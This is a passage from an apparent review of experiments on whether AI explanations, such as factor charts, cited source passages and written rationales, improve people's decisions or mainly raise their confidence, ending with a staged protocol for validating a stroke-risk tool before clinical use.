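Another reason, suggested by the maze experiments, may be that the explanations made checking an answer quicker than solving the question. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. But she can't tell from a patient's record whether the model gave hypertension the right weight.

### When the explanation cites its sources

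A model can also cite outside evidence that readers can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using a tool called CORA. Before answering a question about skin disease, CORA searches medical guidelines and a textbook, then shows the passages it used along with its answer.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

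We can't tell from the experiment how much of this improvement came from the passages, because no group saw CORA's answers without them and no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. But the physicians' judgments of the passages did help predict whether CORA was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise.

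The passages mattered most when a physician and CORA disagreed. This table covers the cases in which only one of them was right.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues consider the result in the bottom row a safety risk. Physicians resisted wrong advice in 92 percent of cases when no passage seemed to support it, but in only 34.8 percent when one did. They suggest that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians didn't reliably notice when this happened.

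This contrast is based on only 48 decisions. It is also observational, because the researchers didn't control which answers had supporting passages. The physicians themselves rated the passages, after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it, while those who were sure of their own answer may have read the same passage more critically. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the passages separately from the answer, but people may not be able to do this fully.

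Even if the contrast is real, the physicians may have been right to be influenced by the passages. In the left column, CORA was right in 121 of 144 disagreements, or 84 percent, so switching was a good policy. The physicians gained 93 right answers by switching and lost 15. In the right column, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases, but the physicians gained only 17 right answers and lost 2. Judged by the total number of right answers, they were too sceptical of advice without support, because always switching would have gained 50 and lost 25.

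#### Passages compared with explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared passages with a model's own explanations. Participants checked facts that a language model had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30 percent of the facts with plausible errors. Some participants received the whole article, some received the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the extracted fact, and others received an explanation written by a language model.

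People who saw the three paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the whole article, and they were faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the facts and missed more errors. This may be partly because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each fact, including the false ones, although it sometimes explained why a false one was wrong instead. Explanations written without this instruction might do less harm.

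Easy access to the evidence may also limit the harm. In an experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people looked at eight factual claims and a language model's verdict on each, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Two documents containing the evidence were one click away. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People used 35.5 percent of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39.5 percent when they saw an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1 percent when they saw an explanation of why the model was uncertain. The differences were not significant.

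The explanations made people less likely to look at the evidence. In the group without them, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that saw them. Even these lower figures are high compared with earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, in which only 10 to 28 percent of people followed links to outside sources. The result might therefore not hold for a tool that puts its evidence on another website.

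One of the earlier experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), compared explanations and sources on factual questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which also made people less likely to rely on those answers, but readers have less warning when an explanation is fluent and consistent.

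### Which findings apply to factor charts?

Few of these experiments showed people anything like a chart. The closest is a survey in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which used Shapley values computed from a language model. The paper's tool, FeatureSHAP, divides a programming request or a piece of code into meaningful parts and gives each part a percentage.

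Vitale and colleagues first checked whether FeatureSHAP gives little weight to parts of a request that don't matter. They added irrelevant sentences, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences an average of 1 to 5 percent of the total, compared with 16 to 19 percent when values were assigned at random.

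They then showed six examples to 37 people, most of them students. In one, GPT-4.1-nano had summarised a function that creates a virtual computer. The line that names the function received 46 percent, and a line that stores the name of an operation received nothing. Colours marked the parts with the highest values. The median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were both 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

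These ratings show that people liked the highlighting, not that it improved their decisions. The survey measured faithfulness by whether people agreed that the highlighted parts were the most important, but that agreement reflects plausibility. The study had no group without highlighting and didn't measure whether participants noticed faulty output. One participant feared accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but not the others. Another would have rewritten the request after seeing that the model had put little weight on one part of it. That second use is promising because the person who writes a request knows which parts should matter.

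In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts from a question that it used in its reasoning. The highlights cut the time that 63 students needed to check answers by nearly 25 percent, but also tended to make them believe that an answer was right. A highlight shows readers where to look, but not whether the model used the fact correctly.

A tool could also combine a chart with a written explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which language models turned SHAP charts into short narratives. People found the narratives more convincing than the charts alone in 93 percent of cases, and they understood the models' reasoning much better. But the narratives didn't change how often people agreed with the models' predictions. Better understanding may still be valuable, for example to an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her, but it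 isn't the same as making better decisions.

The experiment on incomes and grades is probably the most relevant of the main experiments to factor charts. Its participants saw table entries and a prediction, as a stroke tool's users would, and the explanations discussed those entries. The gain on the logic questions is less relevant, because an argument about a logic question is easier to check than a bar in a factor chart.

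A negative bar in a factor chart shows only what lowered the estimate, which is different from an argument that the estimate is wrong. A doctor could argue against the 41 percent in the stroke chart because the 1 percent base rate is a guess, or because the ten factors leave out previous strokes. A developer could print such objections beside the bars and test whether doctors then catch more errors.

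Source passages would be easiest to add when the factors come from text. In the Honeycrisp example from Nan and colleagues, each bar could link to the paragraphs of the industry report that its summary is based on. A reader could then confirm that the report forecasts a smaller crop, but no passage would show that this forecast should count for +1.76.

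## Why can a chart raise confidence without improving decisions?

In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students became slightly more confident but no more accurate after seeing an explanation. A factor chart could affect a doctor the same way if the features that reassure her appear as often in charts of wrong estimates as in charts of right ones. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why confidence can rise without accuracy, some with much better evidence than others.

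### Explanations without content

People may think a system is competent simply because it gives an explanation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), adding an explanation made users rate a system as more reliable and competent. Their overall trust rose whether the explanation consisted of rules, a picture or text. But these explanations had real content, so users may have been responding to what they learned. Testing whether an explanation's presence alone has this effect requires explanations that contain no information.

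Researchers call these placebic explanations. The idea goes back to an experiment in which Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library's copying machine to let them go first with a small job. Sixty percent agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent when the researcher mentioned being in a rush, and 93 percent when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies."

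Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group received no explanations. Another received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third received real ones describing what the app calculated and how certain it was.

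| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it worked | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were small, so the results are only suggestive. If explanations had no effect, a difference as large as 0 versus 4 would occur about 9 percent of the time. Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, because the mother wanted to avoid it only if doing so didn't affect her weight loss too much.

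*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 189 people practised choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security, the public pension. Some received useful explanations from an AI agent, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later. Others received empty explanations, some of which just listed the factors that the best age depends on. A third group received none. On a test without help, people were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but those two groups were equally satisfied with the agent.

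The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people respond well to explanations regardless of their content. Shymanski and colleagues expected people to be more satisfied with the practice session when they received empty explanations than when they received none, but this didn't happen. They also cite a study by Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.

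### Data scientists who misread the charts

Data scientists build models for a living, so they should be harder to mislead. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them use charts to examine a model that predicted incomes. Some used SHAP charts, and others used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each factor.

The researchers had built six problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

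Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half of them saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important factors look the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts had some effect. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and just as willing to deploy the model. One participant wrote that the rearranged charts "help you infer reasonable things about the model".

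About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use. Some had a better reason than the charts, because the models were about 90 percent accurate and participants could see performance figures. Others relied on the tool's reputation. A data scientist in the first study who did not fully understand SHAP values assumed the tool must be showing them for a reason.

### The feeling of having understood

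People often believe they understand how a device such as a crossbow works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read Shapley values.

In one study, 107 online participants saw a table of loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default for each. They then saw the same kind of table with each entry shaded according to its Shapley value. Next, they wrote down how they thought the model worked and took a test on what it would predict for other applicants. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

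| Step | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Seeing the predictions alone | 4.33 |
| Seeing the Shapley values | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their final rating was lower than the one they had given before seeing any Shapley values. In a separate study, 40 people worked under supervision and took more time. Their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to write their explanation.

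This is good evidence that people overrated what they had learned, but weaker evidence that the Shapley values caused this. Participants already rated themselves 4.33 without the values, and some of the rise to 4.75 may be due to the extra time they spent on the task. The study also can't rule out that the values improved people's real understanding, because no group took the test without having seen them.

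Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. They realised the factors affected one another, but often misjudged how much. Some assumed a factor's effect would keep rising or falling with its value, and called the model illogical when it didn't. A doctor with a similarly simple idea of how a stroke tool works may expect to notice when it goes wrong, and so check it less.

### Seeing what one expected

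A doctor who already suspects that hypertension is the main problem may be reassured to see it at the top of the chart. The evidence for this comes mostly from interviews. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies, including one by Naiseh and colleagues on physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some of these clinicians skipped the explanations, and some looked at them only to confirm their first judgment. In a later study by Naiseh's team, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

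An experiment on image recognition offers indirect support. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People who do this may also overestimate a system's accuracy when its explanations are familiar. A direct test would ask doctors which factor they expect to matter most, then vary whether the chart ranks that factor first.

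With a language model, such agreement is especially weak evidence, because the model's training text contains the same medical facts as the doctor's textbooks.

### False precision

The stroke chart gives +1.17 for age and +0.85 for smoking, but the second decimal place isn't meaningful. Each number is an average of ten comparisons, which differ because the model's answers vary and because each comparison uses a different background set. If single comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.5, a little more than one point in the middle of PRISM's scale, the standard error of each bar is 0.5/√10, or about 0.16.

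The bars for age and smoking differ by 0.32, which is 1.4 times the standard error of that difference, so another run might well put smoking above age. The standard error of the sum of the five non-zero bars is about 0.35, so the 95 percent range around the 41 percent estimate would run from about 26 to 58 percent, even if the base rate were exactly right. A plain bar chart doesn't show this uncertainty.

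*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which people placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations, whether or not they had a background in AI. That finding concerns numbers in general, so it doesn't show how much displaying the uncertainty would help.

### What else the picture leaves out

In an ordinary bar chart, every bar starts at zero, so the base rate doesn't appear. A waterfall chart starts at the base rate and begins each bar where the previous one ended, so readers can follow the running total. But the starting point looks as reliable as the rest of the chart, even if someone guessed it.

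A waterfall chart also gives the false impression that its running totals are estimates the model made. In the invented example used earlier to explain Shapley values, the base was −4.6, hypertension contributed 1.4 and age contributed 1.0. If the chart shows hypertension first, the total after that bar is −3.2, or a probability of 3.9 percent. A reader would naturally take this as the model's estimate when given only that the patient has hypertension, but that estimate was 5 percent. The two differ because the bar averages hypertension's contribution over both orders of adding the factors.

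The scale of a chart can also mislead. If software stretches the longest bar to fill each chart, the bar for squad quality (+0.47) in the football example will look as long as the bar for hypertension (+1.64). In a study by Kaur and colleagues, one data scientist complained about mismatched axes, but many others didn't notice them and misjudged how much each factor contributed.

A chart has no bar for factors the model never received, and readers may not think of them. In the shaded table that Chromik and colleagues used, the model used only seven of the columns, and effects smaller than one percentage point were left out. A reader looking at an unshaded entry couldn't tell whether the model had ignored it, barely used it or never received it.

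Interactions between factors are harder to draw than the effects of single factors, and more precise bars would not show whether a lender's model needs both of two factors or whether either one is enough. A developer could describe the largest interaction in a line of text, such as "without hypertension, age would add only half as much", but would have to measure it first.

### Putting the chart into words

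Truss and colleagues tested whether a written explanation makes such charts easier to understand. Each of their 128 participants saw seven visualisations, including a SHAP chart of a patient's risk of death and a chart of factors in credit risk. They saw each one both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that described how to read the chart and what it meant in this case.

With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both changes were statistically significant and were larger for people who rarely used such charts.

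However, the experiment didn't test whether anyone understood the models better or could spot a wrong prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. Participants spent only about 5 percent longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so they may have skimmed the text. The rise in trust closely tracked the rise in felt understanding, but people gave both ratings together, so we can't tell whether one caused the other.

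Some of the additional trust may have been better founded, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any known improvements in accuracy. For example, it wrote beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93 percent of defects, up from 82 percent. Someone who trusts a system more after reading this is responding to its track record, not to a clearer explanation of the chart.

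Martens and colleagues (2025) generated stories from SHAP charts. Marusich and colleagues report that these stories improved understanding, while Truss and colleagues say the study focused on outcomes such as convincingness, speed and confidence. A story can be convincing without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

A chart may misrepresent the model, and a written explanation adds a second source of error because it may misrepresent the chart. A reader who finds the text easier may never look at the chart closely enough to notice if the text describes it wrongly.

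### When explanations lower trust

Explanations don't always increase trust. Of the ten studies of clinicians in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that they could either increase or decrease it. Complex or contradictory explanations could reduce trust.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation lowered people's stated trust in a classifier that was right 97 percent of the time, but made no difference to their trust in one that was right only 3 percent of the time. A classifier that bad is obviously unreliable, so we can't infer from this result whether people would resist a stroke tool that is wrong one time in five. But the drop in trust for the accurate classifier shows that an explanation can make people more sceptical of a system that deserves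 their trust.

Even explanations designed to sound plausible can fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's predictions when given plausible but bogus explanations than when given none. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, which may be easier when judging pop songs than medical risks.

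Explanations can also make users' trust more accurate without improving their decisions. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) built a tool that identified fake news with about 74 percent accuracy. Some users also saw heatmaps of important words or charts of how much each related article contributed. These explanations helped people adjust their trust to the tool's limits but didn't improve their performance at reviewing the news; a user can know that a tool is often wrong without knowing which of its answers to reject.

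### Design changes that researchers have tested

In Chromik and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the online participants lowered their rating of their own understanding after seeing their test results. Most also said the procedure had helped them assess it. The researchers didn't check whether participants then made better lending decisions. A stroke tool could include a short version of this test, in which the doctor would guess the estimate for the same patient without hypertension before the tool ran that prompt.

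Another remedy, which Chromik and colleagues mention, is to make people commit to their own prediction before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, reports that measures of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. Clinicians who worked with Naiseh and colleagues proposed similar changes, such as an extra step to confirm a decision, but did not test them.

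Participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues read GAM charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP charts. They were also more sceptical of the model when the labels on a GAM chart were wrong, but this didn't make them less willing to deploy it. A GAM's curves describe the model exactly because the model is the sum of those curves. Tool builders could get a similar advantage with a language model by computing the estimate from a fixed formula, as BIRD does, although this ignores some interactions.

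A contrastive explanation covers only why a system chose one option instead of another. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on beliefs and goals, people trusted the agent more when given contrastive explanations than when given full ones. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. The agent was trustworthy, so higher trust was a good result, but the same increase would have been harmful with an unreliable agent.

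## How should such a tool be validated before decision makers use it?

Evaluations of explained predictions often end with a questionnaire. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects abnormal heart rhythms with a wearable sensor. A conventional model classifies each heartbeat, SHAP values show which features of the signal mattered, and a language model turns those values into a short report. Of 12 cardiologists who read such reports, 11 agreed that the SHAP report "increases trust".

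With so few cardiologists surveyed, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 61.5 to 99.8 percent. But a larger survey would not have solved the main problem, which is that nobody compared cardiologists' diagnoses with and without the report. The paper's two example reports both explain correct classifications, and its description of the survey mentions no incorrect ones. The model makes mistakes, such as confusing early beats from the upper and lower chambers of the heart at a rate of 6.4 percent. The language model would presumably write equally fluent reports about those beats, and we can't tell from the survey whether cardiologists would have trusted those reports less. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions and not the effect on diagnosis.

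*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explained predictions in medicine. The evaluations typically sampled fewer than 25 clinicians, and 20 used questionnaires, though a few of these also measured accuracy. The review classes clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 evaluations, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Perhaps researchers don't publish failures, but a test that no tool fails can't help a hospital choose between tools. In one of the 31, a study of neurological disorders, clinicians who found the system more explainable tended to perform worse.

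Opinions are also a weak guide to behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated reliance on an AI system explained about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Questionnaires are still useful for finding confusing labels or missing information. To decide whether people should rely on a tool, its developer needs to test its predictions, the contributions it assigns to factors, its effect on people, and its results in everyday use, in that order. This saves money because a tool that fails the cheap early tests doesn't need the expensive later ones. The right pass marks depend on the decision, and the organisation should write them down before it sees any results.

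### Stage 1: the prediction

The test cases should resemble the cases the tool will handle. To test a tool that predicts strokes, a clinic could take 1,000 consecutive past patients, including everyone who stayed well, and give the tool only what the clinic knew before the outcome. Records that have never been public are best, because they can't have been in the language model's training data.

If 4.87 percent of these patients had a stroke, as in the dataset that Nan and colleagues used, there would be about 49 strokes. The clinic should first check that the tool's estimates add up to roughly that number. If they add up to 100, the tool overestimates the risk, even if it ranks the patients well. Next, the clinic should sort patients by estimate and compare each group's estimates with its outcomes. Small groups provide little evidence of whether the estimates are accurate. Among 50 patients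 with estimates near 41 percent, usually between 14 and 27 would have a stroke even if the tool were perfectly calibrated, so the clinic could not tell from this group alone whether the true risk was 41 percent or 35 percent.

The tool also needs competitors:

- the same estimate for everybody, equal to the clinic's own base rate
- the language model's direct answer, averaged over several attempts
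- a published risk formula, or a simple statistical model fitted to the clinic's records

The first of these is harder to beat than it looks. Estimating 4.87 percent for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.046, which seems excellent because 0 is perfect, but the estimate doesn't identify which patients are at risk.

Results from another hospital are not enough to validate a tool for local use. When Khalid and colleagues applied their heart-rhythm model to a dataset from a different source, it still separated normal from abnormal beats fairly well (AUROC 0.915). But its F1 score fell from 0.928 to 0.861, and they attribute most of the new errors to a threshold that no longer suited the data.

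To pass, the tool must beat every competitor's Brier score by more than chance would explain. Its estimates must also match the outcomes within sampling error, overall and in each large group of patients, such as women or people over 75. If only the overall level of the estimates is wrong, the developer can correct the base rate and test again on new patients. If the simple statistical model performs best, the clinic should use it.

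### Stage 2: the contributions

Most of this stage needs only computing time, because it compares the chart with the model's own behaviour.

The developer computes the chart 20 times for each of 50 patients and records how much each bar varies. If age and smoking swap places in a third of the runs, the chart should show them as tied. A bar that changes sign between runs should not appear as a definite plus or minus.

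**Changed reference cases.** The developer recomputes the charts with other reasonable reference cases, such as a woman of 60 instead of a man of 40. The bars will and should change, but the developer checks whether a conclusion that users are likely to draw, such as "hypertension is this patient's main problem", still holds. If it doesn't, the chart has to show the reference case beside the bars, and the test with users has to check that they take it into account.

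Developers can test the explanations by adding a factor whose contribution they know, since nobody knows the true contribution of a factor like hypertension to a language model's estimate. For example, a few lines of code could raise the log-odds by 1.0 whenever the patient's record number is even, without showing that number to the language model. If the reference case has an odd number, the explanation of the adjusted estimate should give every patient with an even number a bar close to +1.0. A second number that nothing in the system uses should get a bar of zero, so any other result shows how large a bar random variation can produce. Another rule could add 1.0 only when two codes occur together, which should give each code a bar of 0.5. These tests can reveal errors in the calculation, but not whether the factors were well chosen or how the model responds when a prompt leaves one out.

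The developer tests the chart on nearby cases by changing one factor in a real patient's description, running the new prompt several times, and checking whether that factor's bar predicted the change in the estimate. This test applies the idea behind the normalised simulatability gain to charts instead of self-explanations. The chart should predict the change better than a rule that ignores the chart, such as assuming that hypertension adds the same amount for every patient.

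A chart passes if it recovers the planted factors within the random variation, gives the same main conclusions when the analysis is repeated, and predicts nearby cases better than the simple rule. If it fails, the developer can still offer the prediction without the chart.

### Stage 3: people

Before recruiting anyone, evaluators should consider how much a chart could help. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the factors and the prediction, because the explanation is calculated from them. This ideal user also knows exactly how the factors relate to outcomes, so a chart may still help real people, but only by getting them to use information that is already in front of them.

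Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore recommend measuring three things in turn: how much an ideal user would gain from the information about each case, how much of that gain people miss without an explanation, and how much of it the explanation recovers in an experiment. They applied this method to the beer and book reviews from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and found that most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgments didn't already reflect. A pilot without explanations would have predicted the disappointing result. A clinic can run such a pilot by asking a few doctors to judge past cases with the prediction alone. If they already do about as well as the information allows, adding a chart can improve their judgments very little.

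#### Four groups

The main experiment needs at least four versions of the tool, with users assigned to them at random.

| What users see | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | Shows whether anything added to the prediction helps |
| Prediction and a confidence figure | Shows whether a simpler display would do as well as the chart |
| Prediction and the real chart | The version under test |
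| Prediction and a shuffled chart | Shows whether the content of the chart matters |

If a tool already gives probabilities, its confidence figure could be a range or a track record, such as "19 of the last 50 patients with estimates like this had a stroke".

A shuffled chart shows the same prediction and the same bars as the real one, but assigns the bars to the wrong factors. In the stroke example, being female might get the +1.64 and hypertension the −0.08. Doctors would quickly notice that error, so researchers should also try a subtler version that swaps bars only among age, hypertension and smoking. If doctors decide equally well with the real and shuffled charts, they aren't benefiting from the information about which factor each bar belongs to. Because this control deliberately misleads people, researchers should use it only in experiments on past cases and explain it to participants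 afterwards.

An experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deceptive hotel reviews shows why a control group with random explanations matters. They highlighted words either according to their influence on the model or at random. In a reanalysis by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, the real highlighting raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over the prediction alone (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 13), and random highlighting raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random version, a reader would have credited all 10 points to the content of the explanations. The most likely reason for the 7-point gain is that any highlighting made people follow the model more, and the model was far more accurate than they were.

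#### Participants, stakes and wrong predictions

The participants should be the people who will use the tool. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Participants should also have an incentive to be accurate, such as payment for correct answers, and work under their usual time pressure. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made clinicians worse at diagnosis when they worked without AI, while those who had AI made up for the loss by relying on it. An experiment without time pressure might therefore underestimate how much a busy doctor will depend on the tool.

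Participants must see enough wrong predictions. If a tool is wrong one time in ten, a doctor who judges 20 cases will see only about two errors, and she might have made one of those mistakes herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by choosing cases so that half of the advice was wrong, although their model was normally right 86 percent of the time.

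For a tool that gives probabilities, researchers can create wrong advice by damaging the tool in a known way, such as by tripling every smoker's odds. If clinicians refer patients above a certain risk, the advice is wrong for each patient whose estimated risk crosses that threshold because of the damage. Researchers should record each doctor's probability estimate as well as the decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed another experiment, in which people assessed whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants did better when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no.

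#### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues devised the two rates that Casolin and colleagues used to measure changes of mind after advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often users who were wrong at first switch to the advised answer when it is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often users who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both rates leave out cases where the user and the tool agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgment the user followed.

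In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged hotel reviews with advice from a model, and half of them saw which words had influenced it. When people were initially wrong and the model was right, highlighting raised the share of cases in which they switched to the model's answer (RAIR) from 29.6 to 38.9 percent. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, the share in which they kept their own answer (RSR) went from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, a change small enough to be chance. People who saw the highlighting were right 56 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Ratings of trust in the AI were almost the same in both groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour.

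The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Casolin and colleagues estimated that RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9 percent higher for explanations with examples than for feature-only explanations, but that RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 percent lower with examples than with no explanation.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose doctors disagree with a stroke tool in 150 cases, and the tool is right in 100 of them and the doctors in 50. With the prediction alone, the doctors switch to the tool's answer in 60 of the 100 cases where it is right and keep their own answer in 35 of the 50 where they are right. With a chart as well, those numbers change to 80 and 20. The doctors therefore reach 20 more right answers in the first group and 15 fewer in the second, a net gain of 5.

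Now suppose the tool gives wrong advice more often, so that the doctor is right and the tool wrong in 80 cases. At the same rates, doctors keep their right answer in 56 of these cases without the chart and in 32 with it. With the chart, doctors still gain 20 right answers elsewhere, but they lose 24 here, a net loss of 4.

| Right answers in disagreements | Tool right in 100, doctor in 50 | Tool right in 100, doctor in 80 |
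|---|---|---|
| Doctor always keeps her answer | 50 | 80 |
| Doctor always follows the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Prediction alone | 95 | 116 |
| Prediction and chart | 100 | 112 |

In general, the change in right answers is

change = C × (change in RAIR) + W × (change in RSR)

where C is the number of cases in which the user is wrong at first and the advice is right, and W is the number in which the user is right and the advice wrong. Here the chart does harm once W exceeds about 67 for every 100 of C. If a missed stroke is much worse than a needless referral, the clinic should count the two kinds of error separately and give missed strokes more weight.

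The table also shows that the chart's net gain in the first column brings doctors only to the level they would reach by copying the tool. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with the tool do better than both people alone and the tool alone. Beating the tool alone requires

RSR × W > (1 − RAIR) × C

With the chart, both sides equal 20 in the first column.

The same formula lets researchers include many wrong predictions and then correct for it. Suppose the hotel-review model had been right 86 percent of the time, as usual, people's rates had stayed the same, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. Their accuracy would then have been about 64 percent without highlighting and 68 percent with it. Copying the model would have given 86 percent. But the rates might change, because people who see fewer errors may check less.

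Asking people for their own answer before showing them the tool's advice can change how they use that advice. Someone who has already worked on a case may rely less on the tool or stick to her first answer. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. If the finished tool will show its prediction immediately, the experiment also needs a group that uses it that way, so that researchers can compare the accuracy of final decisions across groups.

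#### Too much reliance, or reliance at the wrong time?

Guo, Wu and colleagues separate two reasons why people fall short of the best possible result. They may follow the tool too often or too rarely overall, which causes a reliance loss, or follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions, which causes a discrimination loss.

Suppose an ideal user could recognise all the wrong advice in the example's 150 disagreements and get every case right. Without the chart, doctors follow the tool 75 times and get 95 cases right. An ideal user who could follow it only 75 times would get 125 right. So of the doctors' 55 errors, 25 come from following the tool too rarely (the reliance loss) and 30 from following it at the wrong times (the discrimination loss). With the chart, doctors follow the tool 110 times and get 100 cases right, while an ideal user who followed it that often would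 get 140 right. The reliance loss falls to 10, now from following the tool too often, and the discrimination loss rises to 40. The chart made doctors follow the tool more but choose less well when to follow it. In a real experiment the ideal user would do less well, because nobody could detect every error from the available information.

When Guo, Wu and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, they found very little reliance loss. People followed the model somewhat too often, but they missed few right answers as a result. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the model on the wrong questions, and the explanations didn't significantly reduce it. In the hotel-review experiment, telling people how accurate the model was produced a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words did. This is a good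 reason to include a group that sees a confidence figure or a track record, which is much easier to produce than a chart.

#### Passing the test with users

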